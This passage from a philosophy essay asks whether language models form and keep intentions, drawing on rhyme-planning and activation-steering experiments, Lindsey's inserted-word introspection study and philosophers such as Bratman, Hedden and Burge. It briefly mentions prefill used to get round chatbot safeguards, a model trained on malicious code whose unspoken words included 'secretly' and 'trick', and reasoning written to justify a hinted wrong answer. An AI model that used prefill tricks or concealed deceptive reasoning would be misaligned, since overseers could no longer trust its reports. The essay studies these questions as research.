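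This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding that all 23 models, including several from the Qwen 3 family, wrote lines that led up to the rhyme, but the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second could indicate the rhyme, and a slight tendency was enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen steered the model at the end of the first line while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Both results could hold if the Qwen models prepare the line weakly and mostly near its end. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features for particular words that made larger models write a whole phrase, such as "in the night".

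How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when models wrote text in an artificial grammar, their activations before they began writing held information mainly about the next few tokens. When models had to find a path through a network of points, the activations also held a good deal about later steps. Planning ahead matters more in path-finding because a wrong first step can ruin the route.

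Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may not encourage much planning because the model always receives the correct earlier words. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies it anyway. When a model trains on its own output, its mistakes stay in the text it continues from. Many recent models have had a lot of this second kind of training and are much larger than the ones in these experiments, so they may plan further ahead.

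### Williams's verdict

Williams denies that the model was committed to either ending, mainly because it had competing features for "rabbit" and "habit". On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams imagines the model writing the poem ten times, with perhaps seven versions ending in "rabbit" and the others in "habit" or "grab it". All the candidates influence the line, and sampling decides between them. The model's states make some endings more likely, but none of those states determines the ending.

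Williams allows that researchers might still find another state that does settle the outcome. But he suspects that the problem applies to these networks in general, because they always have many features active at once and their task may only require making good continuations more likely.

The competition between the features doesn't depend on sampling, though. The carrot couplet came from greedy decoding, so it would end in "rabbit" every time, yet the "habit" features were still active. Always writing the same ending therefore isn't enough to show that the model has settled on it. We would also have to know whether the model had stopped weighing the alternatives.

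### How the odds change as the line is written

The following figures are invented. Suppose that at the line break, 60% of possible second lines end in "rabbit", 30% in "habit" and 10% in something else. All of them begin "His hunger was". The next word is "like" in 50% of the lines that end in "rabbit", 5% of those that end in "habit" and 20% of the rest. The overall chance of "like" is then:

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.335

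If the program draws "like", the chance of "rabbit" rises to:

0.60 × 0.50 / 0.335 ≈ 0.90

The next word could also be "a", which follows in 10% of the "rabbit" lines, 60% of the "habit" lines and 20% of the rest. The table shows how both versions of the line continue, with similar figures for the later words.

| Second line so far | "rabbit" | "habit" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| His hunger was | 60% | 30% | 10% |
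| His hunger was like | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| His hunger was like a starving | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| His hunger was a | 23% | 69% | 8% |
| His hunger was a powerful | 2% | 96% | 2% |

The odds narrow as a line gets longer because fewer endings fit it. This would happen even if the model were improvising, so narrowing odds don't by themselves show that it is making up its mind. Averaged over every word that could come next, the chance of "rabbit" is still 60%, because increases after some words offset decreases after others.

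Changing the features can distinguish a planning model from an improvising one. Suppose researchers suppress "rabbit" at the line break, leaving the other endings in the same proportion, 75% to 25%. The chance of "like" should fall from about 34% to about 9% (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20) if the planned ending helps to choose the earlier words, but stay at about 34% if the model is improvising. In the real experiment, "like a starving rabbit" changed to "a powerful habit", which is evidence that the planned ending helps to choose the earlier words.

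As in the guessing games, runs with the same text have the same activations. The settling state that Williams leaves open therefore could not be for "rabbit" at the line break in some runs and for "habit" in others. At most, it could favour "rabbit" in every run, with some runs still ending in another word.

### Weighing, leaving open and settling

People also have rival options in mind before they decide. Mara may picture both a dawn and a noon departure while making up her mind, but that doesn't mean she can't form intentions. Perhaps Claude is still deliberating at the line break. But it then starts to write with both candidates influencing the words, which is more like setting out while still undecided between two voyages than like weighing them.

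But setting out undecided can be reasonable if the plan is partial. Mara can leave harbour with a firm plan to sail north and choose between two northern ports on the way. Similarly, a model could settle on a rhyme and leave the word open. Maar and colleagues' results fit this, since steering changed the rhyme much more easily than the word. Rival words would then be compatible with a settled plan, because they would be different ways of carrying it out. However, a strong influence on the rhyme doesn't prove that the model has settled on one. The largest Qwen 3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's couplet experiment missed an exact rhyme about 40% of the time, and it may have failed because it lacked the skill or because it never settled on the rhyme.

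Researchers have also looked for a place in the network where ideas compete and some win. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, describes a small, changing set of unspoken words that a model is ready to say, now or later, and uses in its reasoning. It compares this set with the workspace in global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it at once. Ideas seem to compete for a place in the set to some extent, but the researchers don't know whether the competition is as sharp as in the brain, where, according to the theory, a winner takes over suddenly. Even a sharp competition would only show which ideas the model was using, not whether it had settled on one, because it could be using "dawn" and "noon" together to compare them.

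Another reply to Williams is that the sampled word settles the outcome. Once the program has sampled "like a starving", the line is almost certain to end in "rabbit". But this is closer to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast than to a commitment. "Habit" no longer makes sense after those words, so there is no need to resist it. Bratman's test of commitment requires an alternative that is still possible and has become slightly more attractive.

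The reply works better for Mara. Suppose the program draws "dawn" after "We sail at". The story would still make sense if she sailed at ten, since captains change their minds. But if having said "dawn" makes her turn down the merchant's small fee, the word functions as a decision, even though the program picked it by sampling. Williams's objection therefore applies to Mara before the draw, when several hours are still possible, but it doesn't show that she remains uncommitted afterwards.

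### From a line of verse to a night in harbour

Mara's plan has to last much longer than a line of verse, but distance alone may not be a serious obstacle, since later tokens can still use the activations from the evening scene. Maar and colleagues cite other research in which a prompt hinted at a wrong answer and the model wrote a chain of reasoning to justify it. The suggested answer must have influenced the reasoning long before the model stated it. But the hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could keep referring back to it, as Mara can with her log.

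A more important difference is that the model receives no new information between "His" and "rabbit", whereas Mara hears from the sailor, the harbour master and the merchant. The experiments therefore can't show whether a prepared ending would survive a reason to change it. Injecting "green" later in the line had no effect on Claude, but this was probably because the last word depended on what the network had stored at the line break. A change anywhere else would then never have reached the plan, so the result isn't evidence that the plan was resistant to change.

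Mara's plan is also to do something rather than to say a word. A feature that made "dawn" more likely wherever it could appear would lead her to blurt out the secret when the sailor asked. A state that worked as her intention would have to guide her orders about the casks while keeping "dawn" out of her reply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some evidence that models can use an idea without saying it. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but it was also ready to say words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model trained to write malicious code, they found that such words included "secretly" and "trick". These examples don't show that a plan made in one turn can last through the next fifty.

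Researchers could find out by adapting Maar and colleagues' method. They would steer the model towards noon at a single token at the end of Mara's evening scene, before she has named an hour, and let the story run for fifty turns in which nobody mentions a time. They would then delete the evening scene, give the model only her later orders and have it guess when she means to sail. If it guessed noon more often than it did for stories written without steering, the state at that token would have shaped what she did all night. If the merchant made his offer halfway through, the researchers could also see whether she kept to the plan when she had a small reason to drop it.

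## Whether reading an earlier decision counts as remembering it

Suppose Mara, a simulated captain, writes in her log that the ship sails at dawn, and at sunrise she orders the crew to raise the anchor. The entry affected her order. But a captain who remembers deciding to sail normally just gets on with it, while one who finds the decision in an old log entry learns what somebody decided and can then make up her own mind. Mara's words come from a network that processes the transcript, so she may always be in the position of the captain reading the log.

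### Settling a question and giving evidence about it

If a captain takes the hour as settled, she reads the entry and goes on to the casks. If she treats the entry as evidence, she reasons that someone who knew about the tide and the cargo thought dawn was best. She weighs this with her other reasons, as she would a harbour pilot's advice, and comes to a new conclusion.

The two captains will usually sail at the same time, because a sensible person's decision is good evidence of what is best. They differ when the decision was arbitrary. Suppose the entry records that dawn and noon were equally good, so the captain tossed a coin and got dawn. The toss is no evidence that dawn is better, so if nobody has begun preparing for dawn, a captain who treats the entry only as evidence can toss again. A captain who treats the matter as settled sails at dawn.

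A language model's network and the character it simulates may use the entry differently. The network may use it as evidence about the story, infer that the captain has made up her mind, and generate a captain who doesn't toss again. Similarly, a novelist might check chapter two to find out what her captain decided, then write him as a man who keeps to it. So even if the network only gathers evidence, Mara may treat the hour as settled.

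### Hedden's time-slice rationality

According to Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons*, even a human captain may have no special reason to defer to her own earlier decisions. On his view, rationality applies to time-slices, meaning people as they are at a single moment. *Reasons without Humans* (Lenman 2017) quotes his two principles. Synchronicity holds that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at one time. Impartiality holds that a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden compares past selves to teammates (Dizikes 2026, *Using reason, again and again*).

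One argument for the view concerns what a person's options are. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) imagines a hiker who comes to a swollen creek. She could wade across, but she doubts it, and nobody would call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that her options must be things she can do and believes she can do, and that they must depend only on what she now believes and wants. He thinks that only the decisions she can make at that moment meet all these conditions. If he is right, Mara's options tonight include the decision to sail at dawn but not the sailing itself, and no one can call a whole sequence of her actions irrational.

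Hedden tests this on a Russian nobleman, an example he adapts from Parfit. The nobleman gives money to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes at sixty, and the two gifts cancel out. If he believed when he was young that he would carry out whatever he decided, it was irrational not to decide then against the second gift. But if he did decide against it, and reopened the question at sixty with different preferences, each decision was rational when he made it, although he wasted his money.

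Under Impartiality, Mara should give her own log entry the same weight as an entry by another equally well-informed captain. A character who treats her past decisions only as evidence would then be no less rational than a person. But Hedden's claim is about what rationality requires, and people may have lasting intentions whether or not rationality requires them. Lenman reports that Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is nice to have but not irrational to lack. So on Hedden's view, Mara wouldn't be irrational if she had no lasting intentions, but we can't tell from that view whether she has any.

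Some critics think Hedden misses failures that only show up over time. A review of *Reasons without Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses a student who wants a degree but keeps changing her major. Each day her choice fits her goal, so it is hard to find a moment at which she is irrational, and the reviewer suggests that she may simply lack decisiveness. Mara would be like this student if she named a new hour in every scene. Whether or not she was irrational, she would have no plan to sail at any particular hour.

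*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement applies over time, the requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. If Mara has decided on dawn, she has to arrange for water sometime that evening, though perhaps not at any particular minute. Podgorski (2016) defends requirements on mental processes, which also take time. Lenman objects that if getting things right at each moment were enough, someone who formed all her beliefs and decisions at random and happened to get every one right would be perfectly rational. Hedden can allow requirements on reasoning if they follow from more basic ones about single moments, but Lenman's example suggests that how a person reaches a decision matters in its own right.

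### The planning theorist's answer

Bratman replies to a related proposal, that people keep their resolutions by treating earlier judgments as evidence. Suppose a woman resolves in the morning to drink only one glass of wine at a party, knowing that more will seem like a good idea by evening. At the party she could move her opinion closer to her morning judgment, but by then she believes that judgment was wrong, so it isn't clear why she should. Bratman also points out that the resolution itself plays no part in this reasoning, since she would have the same evidence if she had merely thought one glass was best and resolved nothing.

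Sartre's young man is a clearer case, because he never thought it better to stay with his mother than to fight. His past judgments therefore give him no reason to stay, and only his decision could. Bratman explains that the decision could give him a reason because he may want to govern his life over time. Bratman adds that this wish favours following through only if the person would not regret having done so once the plan is over, which keeps the wish from supporting bad plans such as drinking Kavka's toxin.

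*Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero, 2010) combines the two approaches. Ferrero argues that a decision gives a person a reason to set aside the arguments for and against and act as she decided, which saves her from deliberating twice. But she may rely on the decision only if she has grounds to think she would reach the same conclusion again. So the decision settles the matter in practice, and evidence about her earlier self justifies her in relying on it. Ferrero is less sure about coin tosses. He thinks a person can rationally make a new choice later because the first was arbitrary, whereas Bratman thinks that a person who does so governs her life less well.

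The coin toss would make a good test for Mara. Her log could record that the two hours were equally good and that the coin came up dawn, and in the morning the mate could ask whether noon might do as well. If she used the entry only as evidence of which hour was better, she should choose noon about half the time. If she nearly always chose dawn, the decision itself would be influencing her. To check that she wasn't just repeating the word "dawn", a control story could have the coin settle another ship's sailing time.

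### Quasi-memory

A captain can treat a question as settled without remembering how she settled it. To remember deciding, in the ordinary sense, she must be the person who decided. So it is hard to use memory to explain why Mara in the morning is the same captain as Mara in the evening, because saying that she remembers deciding already assumes that she is.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory in 1970 to avoid this circularity. A person quasi-remembers an event if she seems to remember it from the inside, someone (not necessarily her) did experience it, and that experience caused her apparent memory in the right sort of way. If surgeons could copy the memory trace of a holiday from one brain to another, the recipient would quasi-remember the donor's holiday. Derek Parfit extended the idea to intentions, so that one person could quasi-intend another person's actions.

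If Mara wrote the log entry herself, she meets much of Shoemaker's definition, because the words she wrote in the evening cause her to speak in the morning as someone who decided on dawn. This would be true even if Birch were right that no single interlocutor lasts through the conversation.

It is less clear whether the words are the right sort of cause. Someone who has completely forgotten an accident and reads about it in her own diary has learned about it again, and we wouldn't say she remembers it. She has lost the trace the accident left in her brain, and the diary has replaced it. Mara's case is harder to classify because the activations stored with the entry are like a trace, but the network can rebuild them from the words. Counting only the original activations as memory would therefore run into the same difficulty as counting only the originals as her intention.

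In the fourth version of the story, a user typed the log entry. The user decided what to type but did not decide to sail, so there is no decision to sail for Mara to quasi-remember. If the user had instead copied the entry from another run, in which Mara wrote it herself, the entry would have come from a decision to sail. Mara might then quasi-remember that decision, although she never made it in this run. Her transcript is the same in both cases, so nothing she says can show which case she is in.

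This doesn't show that Mara never remembers anything. People can't always tell false memories from real ones either, but we still distinguish remembering from seeming to remember by what caused the apparent memory. For Mara, we would have to find out who wrote the entry, which may not be clear from the transcript.

### Keeping a conclusion without its argument

Tyler Burge's 1993 paper *Content Preservation* describes a form of memory that doesn't involve recalling the past. When a mathematician uses line 3 of a proof at line 20, she doesn't add the premises that she remembers proving line 3 and that her memory is good. If she did, her theorem would depend partly on facts about her own life. For Burge, memory keeps line 3 and its justification available but adds no support of its own, so if line 3 was a mistake, remembering it doesn't correct it.

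Burge wrote about beliefs, but a plan can persist in the same way. Mara preserves her decision if she goes straight from "We sail at dawn" to the casks. She treats the decision as evidence if she instead reasons that she wrote "dawn" and is a careful captain, so dawn is probably right. The coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied is closer to preservation, since it looked up what it had already worked out from the task list. Mara doesn't need an image of the evening to preserve her decision in this sense, which removes one obstacle to crediting her with memory.

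With a forged entry, there is no earlier decision to preserve. But Burge extends his account to what other people tell us, which he thinks a person may accept without first arguing that the speaker is reliable, unless she has reason to doubt it. A captain can take over a plan in a similar way, as a doctor can adopt a colleague's treatment plan. If she accepts a forged entry that imitates her handwriting and has the casks filled, she intends to sail, although she has no earlier decision to remember. A forged entry could also give Mara an intention in this way, starting when the network first processes it.

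### Spotting a forged entry

If the whole transcript is identical, Mara has to respond the same way to a real entry and a forged one. But a forger often writes something the model would not have written, and the network may detect that.

Suppose that half of all log entries are forgeries. Let m be the probability that the model would write a given hour at that point, and f the probability that a forger would. Then:

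P(forged | hour) = f / (f + m)

In this invented example, the forger picks at random from dawn, noon, dusk and midnight, so f is always 25%:

| Hour in the log | Chance that the model would write it | Chance that it is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 60% | 29% |
| Noon | 15% | 63% |
| Midnight | 1% | 96% |

No one who sees only the transcript can do better than this. If the forger used the model's probabilities, f would equal m, and every entry would have a 50% chance of being forged.

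The same calculation will also make some of Mara's real decisions look forged, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word such as "midnight". A human captain who made an odd choice could remember making it, but the network has no separate record that sampling picked "midnight". It has only the word and the activations from before it, which made the word unlikely.

### Lindsey's inserted words

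In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested how Claude models distinguish their own words from inserted ones. Lindsey showed a model a short sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next message, the user asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models usually called it an accident.

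Lindsey then changed the network's activations to see whether the model would accept the word. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. Lindsey added this vector to the activations at one layer while the network processed the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now said it had meant to say "bread".

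To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer disowned the word. The table shows the results for Opus 4.1:

| Concept added | Where | How often the model disowned the word |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Usually |
| The inserted word | The sentence, before the inserted word | Significantly less often, at some layers |
| A random other word | The sentence, before the inserted word | No comparable drop |
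| The inserted word | The question, after the inserted word | No similar drop |

The test with a random concept shows that the model wasn't simply confused by the interference. The test with a late injection rules out another explanation, that the model accepts "bread" whenever the concept of bread is active as it answers. The timing of the injection matters, as it would if the model were checking what it had been about to say. Lindsey also confirmed that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector had not overwritten the text.

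The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. It had no effect at a layer about two thirds of the way through, where injection had worked best when Lindsey asked models to report injected concepts. Lindsey concludes that models probably use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

Of the nine Claude models Lindsey compared, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Each figure is that model's largest drop across all the layers and injection strengths Lindsey tried. Picking the largest result from many settings tends to produce an apparent effect by chance, so the small drops are weak evidence.

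### Recomputing an answer or consulting an earlier state

Lindsey considers two ways a model might decide whether it meant a word. It might reread the sentence, work out again what it would have said, and compare the result with "bread". Or it might consult the activations from before the reply, which already contained a prediction of the next word. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's "intention", in quotation marks.

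Asking the model more questions can't separate the two explanations, because the earlier activations normally follow from the text:

earlier state = g(text)

Here g stands for what the network computes from the text. A model that recomputes g(text) and a model that looks up the stored result will get the same answer and disown the same words. The injection breaks this link:

earlier state = g(text) + strength × concept vector

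The words are unchanged, so a model that recomputed everything from them would still reject "bread", while a model that consulted the stored state would find a representation of bread there and accept the word. Opus 4.1 often accepted it, so it must have used the earlier activations at least to some extent.

Lindsey suggests that attention could make the comparison. The query for the inserted word would represent what the model said, and the keys from earlier tokens would represent what it was going to say. A poor match would lead the model to disown the word. The mechanism could be useful in ordinary prediction, since it helps to know how surprising the text has been. It could also help a chatbot detect prefilled words, which people often use to get round its safeguards.

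Lindsey notes a range of possibilities between the two explanations, and the experiment leaves some of them open. The program changed the activations for the sentence, but the network computes its prediction for the reply at the last token before it. The injection may have altered that prediction, but it may also have altered what the network stored about the sentence, making "bread" seem a natural answer when the model later worked out which word the sentence brought to mind. Changing only the activations at the last token before the reply would test more strictly whether the model uses its earlier prediction.

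Even on the first interpretation, the model isn't remembering a decision, because the program chose "bread" and the researcher added the state that made the model accept it. If this is a memory, it is a false one. Still, the experiment shows that the model's reports about its earlier intentions can depend on more than the words in the transcript, which counts against the view that it only reads them.

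### Invented reasons and later research

When Opus 4.1 accepted an inserted word, it made up a reason for having thought of the word. In one of Lindsey's examples, it confidently gave a plausible reason, while in the "bread" example, it began to explain the connection and then backed away from the explanation. Lindsey did not count such responses as disowning the word. Shkolnikov's models also gave reasons for choices that resulted from sampling, so Mara's reason for writing "dawn" could be invented even if she was right that she had meant to write it.

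The test covers a single word and a question about it in the next message, and Lindsey used one wording of the prompt. Lindsey describes the models' ability to report on their own states as highly unreliable. Injection also puts a model into a condition that does not occur in training, and the vector for "bread" may carry meanings besides bread.

Later studies have mostly examined another of Lindsey's experiments, in which Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated it on two of the largest open models and reported that they could tell something had been injected but mostly guessed what it was, with "apple" the most common wrong guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) grants that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then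 report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that models have more introspective ability than they show by default, citing work that raised detection to 95.5% with a little extra training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replies that such training may create a new mechanism rather than reveal an existing one.

The criticism about guessing applies less to the inserted words. A mechanism that responded to any irregularity would not explain why the concept of bread made "bread" acceptable when a random concept did not. The objection that the model merely reacts to an irregularity is harder to answer, because a mismatch between a word and an earlier prediction is an irregularity, and a network could detect it without representing the prediction as anyone's intention.

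Two other studies look at prefill directly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognise text they have generated. It told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer a question and then judge whether they had. The instructions told the model to look for abrupt changes of style and for an opening it would not naturally have chosen. A careful reader with no access to the model's earlier states could look for the same things, so success would not by itself be evidence of memory.

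*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model detecting inserted text when asked and a model drifting back to its usual behaviour without mentioning the text. It warns that a model may reject inserted text because it is harmful or out of character for the model, without noticing that anyone inserted it. If a user inserts an entry in which the cautious Mara says she will sail into a storm, she may abandon the plan because it is reckless, and she would do the same if the model had generated the entry itself.

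To find out whether the source of a plan matters to Mara, researchers could adapt Lindsey's method. They would replace the hour in her log with "midnight" and, in half the runs, inject the concept of midnight into the activations just before the entry. A control would use the same injection but keep the original hour, to check whether the injection alone sends her out at midnight. They would ask whether she meant what she wrote, and watch whether she has the casks filled in time and turns down the merchant's small fee. If she keeps to midnight more firmly when the concept was injected before the altered entry, her commitment depends on something besides the written plan. If the injection makes no difference, she treats whatever is in her log as her own decision, even when someone else wrote it.
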